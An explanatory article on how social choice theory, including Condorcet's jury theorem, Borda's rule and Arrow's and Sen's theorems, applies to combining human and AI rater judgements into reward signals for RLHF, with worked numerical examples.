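# Social choice theory and the aggregation of rater judgements into AI training signals

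## How rater judgements become a training signal

Social choice theory studies how a group can combine its members' preferences or judgements into one decision. Its founders, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, argued about how to count votes in eighteenth-century France, and the economist Kenneth Arrow gave the subject its modern form in the 1950s. In the last few years, researchers have applied the theory to the judgements used to train AI chatbots. Companies train these chatbots partly on judgements of their answers, made by people or by other AI models. These raters often disagree, but training usually needs one number per answer, so some procedure has to settle the disagreement, whether or not anyone chose it with disagreement in mind.

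### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes text in reply to a prompt (whatever the user typed). The best-known way to train one on judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the process into three steps. Developers first teach the language model to follow instructions. They then collect judgements from raters and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer to any prompt a single number, the reward. Finally, they have the language model write new answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt.

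Suppose the prompt asks how to tell a flatmate that one is moving out. The model has written a blunt answer, a, and a long apologetic one, b, and a rater prefers a. To learn from this, developers need a rule that links rewards, which nobody can observe, to choices, which they can. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians. It assumes that a rater prefers a to b with probability

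P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))),

where r is the reward. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters: adding ten to every reward changes nothing. Developers then look for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, over all comparisons, the loss

loss = −log P(preferred answer beats the other).

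One update shows the mechanism. Let the reward model currently give a a reward of 0.2 and b a reward of 0.5. It therefore puts the chance that a wins at 1/(1 + exp(0.3)), or 0.43, and the rater's choice of a produces a loss of 0.85. The slope of the loss is −0.57 for r(a) and +0.57 for r(b), where 0.57 is the probability that the model had given to the outcome that did not happen. With a step size of 0.5, each reward moves by 0.29: r(a) rises to 0.49 and r(b) falls to 0.21. The predicted chance of a win for a goes up to 0.57 and the loss comes down to 0.57. (In a real reward model both numbers come out of one large network, so the same step also shifts the rewards of other answers.)

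If a second rater looks at the same pair and prefers b, the next step moves the rewards back by almost as much, leaving them within a hundredth of where they started. With many raters, the steps balance out once the predicted probability equals the share who preferred a. If seven in ten did, the gap between the rewards settles at the natural logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85. This process already combines conflicting judgements, although it looks like ordinary curve fitting.

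The last step, training the policy, can magnify the raters' preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard formulation, in which the policy maximises its average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. Developers approach this maximum gradually. The policy writes a batch of answers, and an algorithm makes those that scored above a baseline more likely and the rest less likely. At the maximum, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(βr), where r is its reward and the constant β sets how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose the starting model wrote answers a and b equally often, and a's reward is higher by 0.85, as above. At β = 1 the trained model writes a 2.3 times as often as b, which matches the raters' seven-to-three split. At β = 5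 it writes a about 69 times as often, even though three in ten raters preferred b.

### Three separate choices

A developer decides what to ask the raters, how to combine their replies, and what number to give the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the policy). These three decisions are easy to confuse.

Raters can pick the better of two answers, rank several, score each answer, or judge each one against a list of criteria. Developers may convert these judgements into another form before training. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked raters to rank between four and nine answers to a prompt, then broke each ranking into pairs, six for four answers and 36 for nine. Anthropic's early work had raters mark their preference on an eight-point scale but kept only which answer they preferred. When Meta trained Llama 2, it also used the strength of preference, requiring a wider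 gap between the two answers' rewards where raters had seen a bigger difference, but it dropped this for Llama 3 after the gains shrank. Lambert, who recounts all three cases, describes reducing judgements to "chosen" and "rejected" as the most common practice.

Training can also convert pairwise comparisons into scores. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses ordinary pairwise preferences to train a judge that scores each answer on its own. The judge earns a reward when its scores put the two answers in the same order as the human rater did. Choosing between comparisons and scores therefore means deciding both which raters find easier to report and which the optimiser should receive.

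How to combine the judgements is a separate decision. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems take a majority vote on each pair before fitting anything, and treat the size of the majority as noise. A seven-to-three majority then produces the same label as a unanimous vote. In the example above, the fitted gap would no longer settle at 0.85. The data would contain only wins for a, so the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, and only other constraints on the training would limit the gap.

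*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report by the chip maker NVIDIA on one of its open models, documents all three decisions in unusual detail. In the RLHF stage, the rater is a language model, called an LLM judge. It reads two answers, reasons about them, gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and adds a ranking score from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). The policy writes 16 answers to every prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons, so the developers arrange the answers in a circle and have the judge compare each one only with its two neighbours, which takes 16. Each answer appears once as the first of a pair and once as the second, to reduce the effect of any bias towards one position. An answer's basic reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores.

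The formula uses the ranking score only when the two helpfulness scores tie. If both answers get a 4 and the ranking score is 2, the formula changes their scores to 5.5 and 2.5, a gap of three points, while answers with scores of 4 and 3 keep their gap of one point. A difference that appears only in the ranking can therefore count for more than a difference in the helpfulness scores. Before the scores reach the optimiser, NVIDIA also adds a bonus, not based on any rater's judgement, for brevity relative to the other answers to the same prompt, because the policy had begun to produce longer and longer reasoning. In a later model, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA kept the same kind of judge and the same way of averaging scores but had the judge compare every pair of answers.

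### Who the raters are now

AI models now make many of the judgements that human raters used to make. Lambert puts the price of a human preference at a dollar or more, and that of an AI preference at less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human judgements as noisy but not very biased, and AI judgements as consistent but biased. This matters for aggregation because adding raters averages out noise but does not remove a bias they share. Lambert does not think human data has become dispensable, and reports that companies still treat it as a major advantage over competitors.

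Recent training recipes use the judge at different points. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA had a judge pick the best of several candidate replies in a conversation, then trained the model to imitate that reply, so the policy received no reward in that stage. Conversation was also one of fifteen kinds of task in the reinforcement learning that followed. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model, which outputs a single number, with the policy itself for tasks that are hard to check. It trained the policy to respond and to judge at the same time, using only a small set of human annotations.

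DeepSeek guides this judging with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge applies to an answer one by one. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) describes how rubrics are becoming reward functions for tasks that have no mechanical test of success. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an AI model writes a rubric for each question and labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, with a corresponding weight. Some criteria leave little to dispute. For example, one rubric that Lambert reprints, for a request to suggest museum exhibits, requires exactly five artefacts. Another of its criteria is a sense of intrigue and mystery, and two judges may disagree about that just as they would have about the whole answer.

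### Why open-ended answers are harder than an election

A computer can check a sum against a known answer or run tests on a piece of code, so raters' opinions hardly matter for these tasks. Open-ended outputs, such as advice or essays, cannot be checked this way. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. A reader may well prefer one, but no fact would show that someone who preferred the other was wrong.

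In an election, voters choose among candidates known in advance, and nearly all of classical social choice theory starts from such a list. With a chatbot, it isn't obvious what the candidates are. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) considers several possibilities: the handful of answers a rater sees, all possible answers, or probability distributions over answers. Distributions could make sense because language models already reply partly at random, and on a controversial question it might be fairer not to give everyone the same reply.

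A reward model must also score answers that nobody has judged. Halpern and colleagues point out that it has to generalise in three directions at once: to new answers, to new prompts, and from the raters it learned from to the wider population of users. At each step of its RLHF stage, Nemotron 3 Nano generated 16 answers to each of 128 prompts, or 2,048 new texts that no human rater had seen. A voting rule that only specifies how to count ballots already cast is of little use here, because training needs a rule that still gives sensible results when a model extrapolates from a small sample of comparisons.

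### A cycle that no rewards can reproduce

One number per answer may be the wrong way to summarise raters' judgements, even with a short list of answers and complete data. Condorcet found the reason in 1785. Suppose three raters rank three answers as follows.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | C |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A |
| Rater 3 | C | A | B |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer answer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. No answer is a Condorcet winner, one that a majority prefers to each of the others in head-to-head comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the same pattern with three equal groups of voters, and stresses that it arises even though every individual ranking is consistent.

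To match these majorities, a reward model would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A). The first two imply r(A) > r(C), which contradicts the third. Under the Bradley–Terry model, matching a two-thirds majority requires a reward gap of log 2, about 0.69. The three gaps r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) would then have to total about 2.08, but they always sum to zero. If the data contain each pair equally often, the loss is lowest when all three rewards are equal. The reward model then gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, although two-thirds of the raters prefer one of them.

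Missing comparisons make this worse. Suppose the raters compared A with B and B with C, but never A with C. The model then fits both sets of comparisons exactly and scores A 1.39 above C. It predicts that a rater would choose A over C with probability 0.8, although two of the three raters would choose C.

Once a cycle exists, the choice of aggregation rule (the procedure that turns many judgements into one result) can decide the outcome by itself. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, in which three respectable rules pick different winners from the same ballots. Under Borda's method, which awards two points for each first place and one for each second, C wins. Under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and counts again, A wins. Under ranked pairs, which breaks the cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, B wins.

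### Error or a difference in values

How a developer should handle disagreement among raters depends on its cause. For example, raters might compare two answers to the prompt "Why is it hotter in summer than in winter?" One explains the tilt of the Earth's axis, and the other says, fluently and confidently, that the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer. If three raters in ten prefer the second answer, they are mistaken, because the Earth is near its farthest point from the Sun during the northern summer. Condorcet's jury theorem applies to this kind of disagreement, where the question has a correct answer and some raters get it wrong. It shows that if raters are right more often than not and err independently, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be correct.

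A user might instead ask, "My father has dementia. Should I care for him at home or find him a place in a care home?" One answer focuses on what children owe their parents, the other on the user's own health and job. Three raters in ten may again prefer the second, but they need not have missed any fact. They weigh the same considerations differently. Here raters are more like voters than jurors, and the relevant result is Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy every condition on a short list of plausible ones.

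Real prompts often mix the two, since an answer about care homes can also get the costs wrong. Standard RLHF does not try to separate them. As Conitzer and colleagues and Halpern and colleagues both observe, it assumes that all the judgements are noisy reports of a single true reward. Seven preferences against three therefore produce the same gap of 0.85 for both prompts, and strong optimisation turns both into odds of 69 to one. For the question about summer, this improves on the raters' judgements. For the other prompt, it nearly eliminates from the chatbot's replies an answer that three in ten raters thought was better.

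## Condorcet's jury theorem and the view that raters estimate one right answer

When raters compare the two explanations of why summer is hot, one answer is better, and each vote is evidence about which. One view of how to combine judgements treats this as the normal case. On this view, one answer is better regardless of how anyone votes, raters detect it imperfectly, and a developer pools their votes to reduce error, as a surveyor does by measuring a distance several times. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, starts from this assumption in its work on errors by human raters. In *Cognitive Science*, a page of its research agenda, it supposes that a model's outputs have some "in-theory knowable ground truth quality", even if nobody can discern it immediately.

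Many requests to chatbots have a right answer that does not depend on what raters think, such as a tax deadline, a drug dose or the bug in a program. Advice is more contestable, but the view can apply to it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that theorems of this kind need only some fact that makes one option correct, whoever votes and however they vote. The fact can be a moral one, or one that a society constructed before the vote. A developer's written guidelines for raters could serve the same purpose, since two raters who disagree about whether an answer follows them may well disagree about something that has a right answer. A developer could also ask which answer most users would prefer, which is a fact about users that a rater can get wrong. But following the guidelines and pleasing most users are different standards, and a rater asked only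 "Which answer is better?" has to choose between them.

Disagreement among raters does not refute the view either, because good raters who make occasional mistakes will often disagree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate what happens when twenty independent advisers are each right 90% of the time. The majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, but at least two advisers are on each side in about 61%.

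### The theorem

Condorcet's theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. Each of n raters votes for the correct option with the same probability p, which is above one half. The votes are independent: once we know which option is correct, one rater's vote tells us nothing more about another's. The majority decides, and n is odd so that there are no ties. The probability that the majority is right is then

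P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n. Each term gives the chance that exactly k raters are right. By the theorem, this probability rises as n grows and approaches 1. If p is below one half, it falls towards 0 instead.

| Raters | Majority right if p = 0.68 | Majority right if p = 0.45 |
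|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 45% |
| 3 | 76% | 43% |
| 9 | 87% | 38% |
| 25 | 97% | 31% |

Two raters added to a panel with an odd number of members can change the result only if the panel was split by a single vote and both side with the minority. They are p/(1 − p) times as likely to correct a wrong majority as to overturn a right one, so enlarging the panel helps whenever p exceeds one half. The probability of a correct majority approaches 1 because, by the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes in a large panel settles close to p, which is more than half.

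The size of the majority also affects how likely it is to be right. If both options were equally likely to be correct beforehand, a lead of m votes puts the odds that the majority is right at (p/(1 − p))^m. With p = 0.68, a 5–4 majority is right 68% of the time, the same as a single rater, while a 9–0 majority is right 99.9% of the time. Sasahara and colleagues give a similar example with fourteen advisers and p = 0.7. The majority has a 93.8% chance of being right before anyone sees the votes, but 84.5% once the split is known to be 8–6.

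These odds differ from what a reward model learns. Suppose seven raters in ten prefer answer a. With p = 0.68, the odds that a is better are about 20 to one. If seventy in a hundred prefer it, the odds exceed ten trillion to one. The Bradley–Terry gap is 0.85 in both cases because it predicts how often a rater will choose a, which is 70% of the time in both. Someone who thinks raters are estimating a fact therefore has a reason to reduce a large panel's votes to a majority label before training, although neither the odds nor the gap measures how much better a is.

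### Raters of unequal skill

Real raters differ in competence, so a simple majority can be less accurate than the best rater. Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right only 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to ask the first rater alone.

Weights solve this problem if the developer knows each rater's competence. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, set out the optimal rule, which Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush found in 1982. Rater i's vote gets the weight

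w_i = log(p_i / (1 − p_i)),

the logarithm of the odds that the rater is right, and the option with the larger total wins. The reason is that the probabilities of independent votes multiply, so their logarithms add, and comparing the two totals amounts to asking which option makes the observed votes more probable. In the example, the weights are 2.20 for the strong rater and 0.41 for each of the others. Six raters of the weaker kind would have to agree before they could outvote the strong one. A rater who is right half the time gets no weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because such a rater's vote is evidence for the other option.

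A developer who doesn't know the raters' competences can estimate them from test questions, but Berend and Kontorovich show that this causes problems. A rater who gets three test questions out of three right has an estimated competence of 1 and an infinite weight. For small samples, they analyse a more cautious weight, the estimated competence minus one half, but a rule with this weight can't take full advantage of one outstanding expert. No rule that uses only the test results is best for every possible set of true competences.

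### Estimating skill without an answer key

Test questions with known answers are scarce where answers are hard to check. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dealt with the same problem in medical records, where different observers record a patient's condition and the true condition is unknown. Their method estimates the true labels and the observers' error rates together. For each observer, it estimates the probability of each response given each possible true label, so it can represent an observer who errs more in one direction than in the other.

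The procedure starts with provisional labels, such as the majority votes. It computes each rater's error rates by comparing their responses with the current labels, then uses those error rates to recompute the probability of each label. It repeats these two steps until the error rates and probabilities stop changing.

Suppose three raters have judged 100 pairs of answers and agreed with the majority on 95, 90 and 60 of them, respectively. If we take these rates as their competences and assume, for simplicity, that each rater errs equally in both directions, their weights are 2.94, 2.20 and 0.41. On a pair where the first rater disagreed with the other two, the first rater's weight of 2.94 exceeds their combined weight of 2.60, so the probability that the first rater was right is now 0.58. In the next round, that pair counts as 0.58 of a success for the first rater and 0.42 of a success for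 each of the others.

Because the method relies only on the raters' agreement, it cannot detect an error that most of them share. It counts their agreement as evidence that they are right and lowers its accuracy estimate for any rater who avoids the error. *RoPoLL* (2026), a paper on combining scores from LLM judges, states that if a majority of judges can fail in arbitrary ways, nobody can identify the true score without further assumptions. Weaker dependence between raters also reduces accuracy. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), panels of LLM judges lost accuracy because they did not vote independently. Dawid and Skene's method and weighting by accuracy recovered at most 11% of that loss, even when the researchers supplied the correct answers.

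Weighting can still bring a modest gain. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, estimated the accuracy of several language models from how the models agreed with one another, then applied the log-odds weights. In one test, on a dataset of compared chatbot answers called UltraFeedback, a majority vote of four models chose the dataset's preferred answer 72.2% of the time, and a weighted vote chose it 73.7% of the time. Adding four weaker models lowered these figures to 70.2% and 72.4%. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the difference between the two rules is more informative than the percentages themselves. The dataset's preferred answers are also judgements, so "accuracy" here means agreement with another judge.

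### More than two options

Christian List and Robert Goodin extended the theorem in 2001 to plurality voting, in which the option with the most votes wins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this version requires only that each rater be more likely to choose the correct option than any other single option, so raters can be right less than half the time. With four options, a large panel will find the right one even if only 30% of its members choose it, as long as no wrong option attracts as many. If one wrong option draws 35% of the votes, the panel will choose that option instead.

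Condorcet also tried to recover a whole ranking. Suppose the options have a true order, and each vote on a pair matches that order with the same probability p, above one half, independently of every other vote. If a candidate order agrees with s of the N pairwise votes, the probability of those votes under that order is p^s (1 − p)^(N − s). The order that makes the votes most probable, called the maximum-likelihood estimate, is therefore the one that agrees with the most votes. On this view, a Condorcet cycle results from errors in the votes, and the remedy is to overrule as few votes as possible. This doesn't produce a single ranking for the three raters in the earlier cycle, because the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B each agree with five of the nine pairwise votes.

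Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, confirmed that this rule finds the most likely ranking, but corrected Condorcet's claim that an option which beats every other by majority is always the most likely to be the best. Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate of the best option. Suppose three raters rank the answers A-B-C and two rank them B-C-A. Answer A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner, and A-B-C is the most likely order. But B beats C by five votes to none and loses only narrowly to A. If all six orders were equally likely at first and p is 0.55, summing the probabilities of the orders that put each answer first gives B a 44% chance of being best and A a 40% chance. If p is 0.68, A leads by 59% to 40%. When single votes are unreliable, an answer's total votes across all its comparisons, which Borda's rule counts, are better evidence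 of its quality than a narrow majority.

Even people who agree that there is one right answer may need different aggregation rules for different purposes. A developer who wants the single best reply for the policy to imitate is estimating something different from a developer who wants to rank all the replies.

### What raters can vote on

Open-ended outputs come without a shared list of options, so a developer has to turn the task into a smaller question that every rater answers. The simplest is which of two given answers is better, and the original theorem applies directly to it. The theorem also applies to a yes-or-no criterion, such as whether a letter to a flatmate mentions the notice period in the lease. When there are several criteria, the majorities on each can imply a different verdict from the majority on the answer as a whole. Which procedure is more reliable depends, roughly, on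 whether raters are better at judging the separate criteria or the whole answer.

Scores need different assumptions. The average of many independent scores approaches the true score if the raters' errors cancel out. If the whole panel is half a point too generous, the average will be half a point too high, however many raters take part. That error does no harm in training if it affects every answer equally, since only the gaps between answers matter. A tendency to be generous to confident answers is harmful because it changes those gaps.

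The median, or middle score, tolerates more error. The philosopher Michael Morreau proved in 2021 that the median of many independent grades approaches the right grade if the chance of the right grade exceeds the difference between the chances of grading too high and too low. If an answer deserves 4 out of 5, for example, and 30% of raters give it a 4, 45% grade it lower and 25% grade it higher, the difference is 20 points. That is less than 30, so with enough raters the median will be 4. If an answer deserves a 5, raters can err only by grading too low, so more than half must give it a 5. Optimisation pushes a policy towards the top of the scale, where this condition is hardest to meet.

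### When the wrong answer is the persuasive one

The theorem's most fragile assumption is that p, the probability that a rater is right, stays above one half. Competence depends on the item as well as the rater. People who can usually tell a good explanation from a bad one may still prefer a fluent answer that says summer is warm because the Earth is closer to the Sun. If 55% of raters prefer it, p is 0.45, and a majority of nine raters will choose the correct explanation less often than a single rater would.

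Average competence can hide such items. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the pairs and 20% of the time on the rest, where the worse answer is more persuasive. Their average competence is 0.68, the figure used earlier, but a majority of nine is right on only 79% of pairs, not 87%. Even a very large panel would not exceed 80%. On the difficult fifth, a single rater is right 20% of the time, while a majority of nine is right only 2% of the time.

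The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann turned this observation into a theorem. It requires that competence exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Accuracy then still improves with the size of the panel, but it approaches the share of questions on which raters tend to be right, plus half the share on which they are as likely to be right as wrong. Dietrich also identified a tension between the two original assumptions. Raters who never meet can make the same mistake because they have read the same misleading text. To treat their votes as independent, one has to separate out the questions on which they share such an influence, and on some of those questions they will be wrong more often than right.

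This is a serious objection to collecting more votes as a general remedy. It is probably more serious in training than on a jury, because the policy learns to write whatever raters reward. If they reward confident errors, pairs containing such errors may become more common as training proceeds. AISI also assumes that the model knows more about the task than its human raters, which makes these errors harder to catch.

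Weights based on overall competence help only a little. Ai and colleagues collected 13,886 multiple-choice questions on which at least two of their four stronger models had picked the same wrong option. The majority vote was right on 17% of these questions and the weighted vote on 25%.

The psychologist Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed a method for crowds that share a misconception, which selects the answer that more people choose than would be expected. People who know an unpopular truth often also know that it is unpopular, so the method can select the right answer even when it lacks a majority. Ai and colleagues report that this has worked in many studies of people. In their simulation of four voters with competences from 0.6 to 0.9, however, it did worse than a plain majority, scoring 80% against 85% for two options. The simulated voters were independent and better than chance, conditions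 in which a majority does well, so the result is little evidence about crowds that share a misconception.

### Confidence and discussion

Another proposal is to let raters say how sure they are. AISI's agenda suggests that developers could then give less weight to judgements a rater is unsure about, or to raters whose stated confidence poorly predicts whether they are right. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, also lists collecting raters' confidence as a possible remedy for unreliable labels.

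If a rater's stated confidence replaces p in the log-odds formula, one vote with 90% confidence outweighs five opposing votes with 60% confidence. This weighting improves the result if raters who say 90% are right nine times in ten. But when a pair includes a persuasive wrong answer, the raters it persuades may be the most confident, and the weights then amplify their mistake.

Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, analyses a version of Condorcet's model in which unsure voters abstain. Voters answer practice questions, learn which answers were right, and estimate their own reliability. They vote on the final question only if they are confident enough that their reliability exceeds one half. A voter who starts with no information and gets three practice questions right and two wrong is about 65% confident that its reliability exceeds one half, so it votes under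 a 50% threshold and abstains under a 75% threshold. Karge proves a jury theorem for the voters who remain and checks the results by simulation. But the model assumes that a voter's reliability is the same on every question. The filter therefore removes people who are bad at the task in general but doesn't stop a good rater from voting on an unusually deceptive item.

Discussion before the vote could help with those items, because one rater who knows about the tilt of the Earth's axis can tell the others. It also makes the raters' errors less independent, but some loss of independence may be worth accepting. Nine independent raters with p = 0.6 reach a correct majority 73% of the time, and three with p = 0.7 do so 78% of the time. If discussion raises competence from 0.6 to 0.7, the majority is therefore right more often, even if the nine votes are then only as informative as three independent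 ones.

Experiments on whether groups make this trade well have had mixed results. AISI cites 2018 work by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues as evidence that discussion can have outsize effects on collective accuracy. By contrast, Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which both individuals and small groups struggled with potentially misleading evidence and often treated correlated signals as independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussion can be expected to improve judgement in most cases, but groups sometimes spread misleading evidence or follow a bad leader. None of this work measured the effect on a trained model, and AISI lists both confidence weighting and discussion as open research questions.

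Weighting raters by skill also requires a standard of accuracy, and Dawid and Skene's method derives that standard from the raters' own judgements. Suppose ten raters judge replies to the question about a father with dementia and to many similar questions. Seven put family duty first, and three put the user's own health and job first. The method will infer that the answers the seven prefer are correct and that the other three raters make many errors. If it estimates competence at 0.9 for each of the seven and 0.5 for each of the three, their weights are 2.2 and zero. The three then have no influence, even over whether an answer gets the cost of a care home right, which they may know better than the others.

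## Arrow's theorem and the view that raters are voters with different values

Dawid and Skene's method silences the three raters who put the user's health and job first, although they may differ from the other seven only in their values. On a second view, which starts from such differences, there is no right answer against which a developer could check an aggregation rule. The developer can still judge the rule by how it treats the raters, for example whether it counts them equally and follows their judgement when they all agree. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) points out that social choice theorists designed such requirements, called axioms, for cases that lack an obvious true answer.

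This approach works very well for a choice between two answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952: majority rule is the only rule that accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively to changes of vote. The last condition means that a switch to an option never hurts that option and breaks a tie in its favour. The theorem justifies taking a majority vote on the two replies about the father without assuming that either is correct.

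The view also suggests a different reason for weighting raters unequally. In the jury setting, a vote's weight depends on the rater's skill. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed that, to maximise total utility, the weight should be proportional to how much the voter stands to gain or lose. Under this rule, someone who might have to give up a job counts for more than a paid rater who will never meet the father.

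### What the theorem says

Arrow considered choices among three or more options. In his framework, each member of a finite group of at least two people ranks every option on a fixed list, perhaps with ties. A rule turns every combination of rankings into a collective verdict on each pair of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions on such a rule, and each has a counterpart in reward modelling.

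| Condition | What the rule must do | Counterpart in reward modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Accept every combination of rankings | The training method works whatever the raters prefer |
| Social ordering | Produce a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties | Each answer has one reward, so the rewards cannot form a cycle |
| Unanimity (weak Pareto) | Rank x above y if every rater does | If every rater prefers x to y, x has the higher reward |
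| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Rank x and y using only the raters' preferences between x and y | A change in raters' views of other answers never changes the order of the rewards of x and y |
| No dictator | Give no rater's strict preferences automatic priority over everyone else's | No single rater's preferences always fix the order of the rewards |

Arrow's theorem states that with three or more options, no rule satisfies all five conditions.

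Arrow required the rule to accept every combination of preferences because people choose a rule before they know what the voters prefer. The same reasoning applies to reward modelling, since developers usually choose a loss function before they collect the judgements. Pairwise majority voting meets every condition except the second, because it can produce cycles. A reward model meets the second automatically, so it must fail at least one of the others.

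According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), standard reward modelling ranks answers by their total wins, as Borda's rule does, when raters give full rankings and every pair is compared equally often. It therefore fails independence. In the earlier example, three raters rank the answers A-B-C and two rank them B-C-A, so B has seven wins and A has six. If the two raters move C to the bottom, giving B-A-C, A has eight wins and B still has seven. A overtakes B even though no rater has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

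### Why the conditions conflict

Arrow's proof shows that any rule satisfying the other four conditions must have a dictator. A group of raters is decisive if, for any two answers, the collective ranking puts one above the other whenever everyone in the group does, regardless of how the other raters rank them. By unanimity, the group of all raters is decisive. The proof then shows that any decisive group with more than one rater contains a smaller decisive group, so some single rater must be decisive, and that rater is the dictator.

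The proof first shows that a group of raters who can decide the ranking of one pair of answers can decide every pair. Suppose the group gets its way on A over B even when everyone else prefers B to A. Let its members rank the answers A-B-C, and let everyone else put B above both A and C, ranking A and C in any order. The collective ranking puts A above B because the group does, and B above C because everyone does. By transitivity, it also puts A above C. By independence, this result can depend only on how the raters rank A against C. The members all prefer A, and the others could hold any view, so the group always gets its way on A over C. Similar steps prove the same for every other pair.

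The next step is to split a decisive group into two parts and arrange everyone's rankings in Condorcet's cycle. The first part ranks the answers A-B-C, the second ranks them B-C-A, and all other raters rank them C-A-B. Both parts of the group prefer B to C, so the collective ranking puts B above C. If it also puts A above C, the first part has won alone, because everyone else prefers C to A. If it doesn't, it must put B above A, and the second part has won alone, because everyone else prefers A to B. In both cases a smaller group has won on one pair against all the other raters, so by the previous step it is decisive on every pair. Repeating the split eventually leaves a single decisive rater, who is a dictator.

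### Two conditions with the same name

Researchers often say that the Bradley–Terry model satisfies "independence of irrelevant alternatives". They mean a condition that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, not Arrow's condition of the same name. Luce's condition requires the odds of choosing one option over another to stay the same whatever other options are available. When the Bradley–Terry model is extended to lists of more than two answers, the probability of choosing an answer is proportional to exp(r), where r is the answer's score. The odds of a against b are then exp(r(a) − r(b)) on every list that contains both.

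Luce's condition concerns changes to the list of options while preferences stay fixed, whereas Arrow's concerns changes in preferences over a fixed list. Luce's is also a claim about how people choose, so it can be false. Suppose seven raters in ten prefer the blunt message to a flatmate and three prefer the apologetic one, and the developer adds a second apologetic message that is almost identical to the first. Under Luce's condition, the three messages would be chosen in the ratio 7:3:3, so the blunt message would fall from 70% to 54%. More plausibly, the raters who like apologies would split between the two similar messages, leaving the blunt one at 70%.

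A method can satisfy either condition without the other. The rewards fitted to the five raters above violate Arrow's condition, even though the Bradley–Terry model satisfies Luce's by construction. Pairwise majority voting satisfies Arrow's, but its results can form a cycle that no rewards can reproduce.

Arrow may have contributed to the confusion. To motivate his condition, he described a candidate who dies after the vote, and argued that the choice among the survivors shouldn't depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the list of candidates changes in this story while the voters' preferences stay the same. Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had mistaken his condition for another one, though other scholars disagree.

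### Can one model be aligned to everyone?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, argues that RLHF cannot align one model to everyone. Mishra infers from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule lets developers train a model while treating all raters equally. Mishra then uses a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen to reach the stronger conclusion that any model trained democratically will violate some users' private ethical preferences.

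The inference from Arrow's theorem goes too far. Borda's rule treats all raters equally and always produces a ranking, but it violates independence. The theorem does imply that developers must choose among imperfect rules, and that two developers with the same raters may end up with different models. Mishra's practical proposal, that developers disclose their voting rule in each model's documentation, depends only on this weaker claim.

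Sen's theorem, which concerns individual rights, shows that no rule can accept all preferences, avoid cycles, respect unanimity and also give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each. Sen's example was about who should read a scandalous novel, but it carries over to chatbots. Suppose a chatbot could swear at user 1 only, at user 2 only, or at neither. User 1 would most like it to swear at neither, but would rather be sworn at than let user 2 enjoy it. User 2 would most like it to swear at user 1 only, then at user 2 only, then at neither. If user 1 decides what user 1 hears, "neither" ranks above "user 1 only". If user 2 decides what user 2 hears, "user 2 only" ranks above "neither". But both users prefer "user 1 only" to "user 2 only", which completes a cycle.

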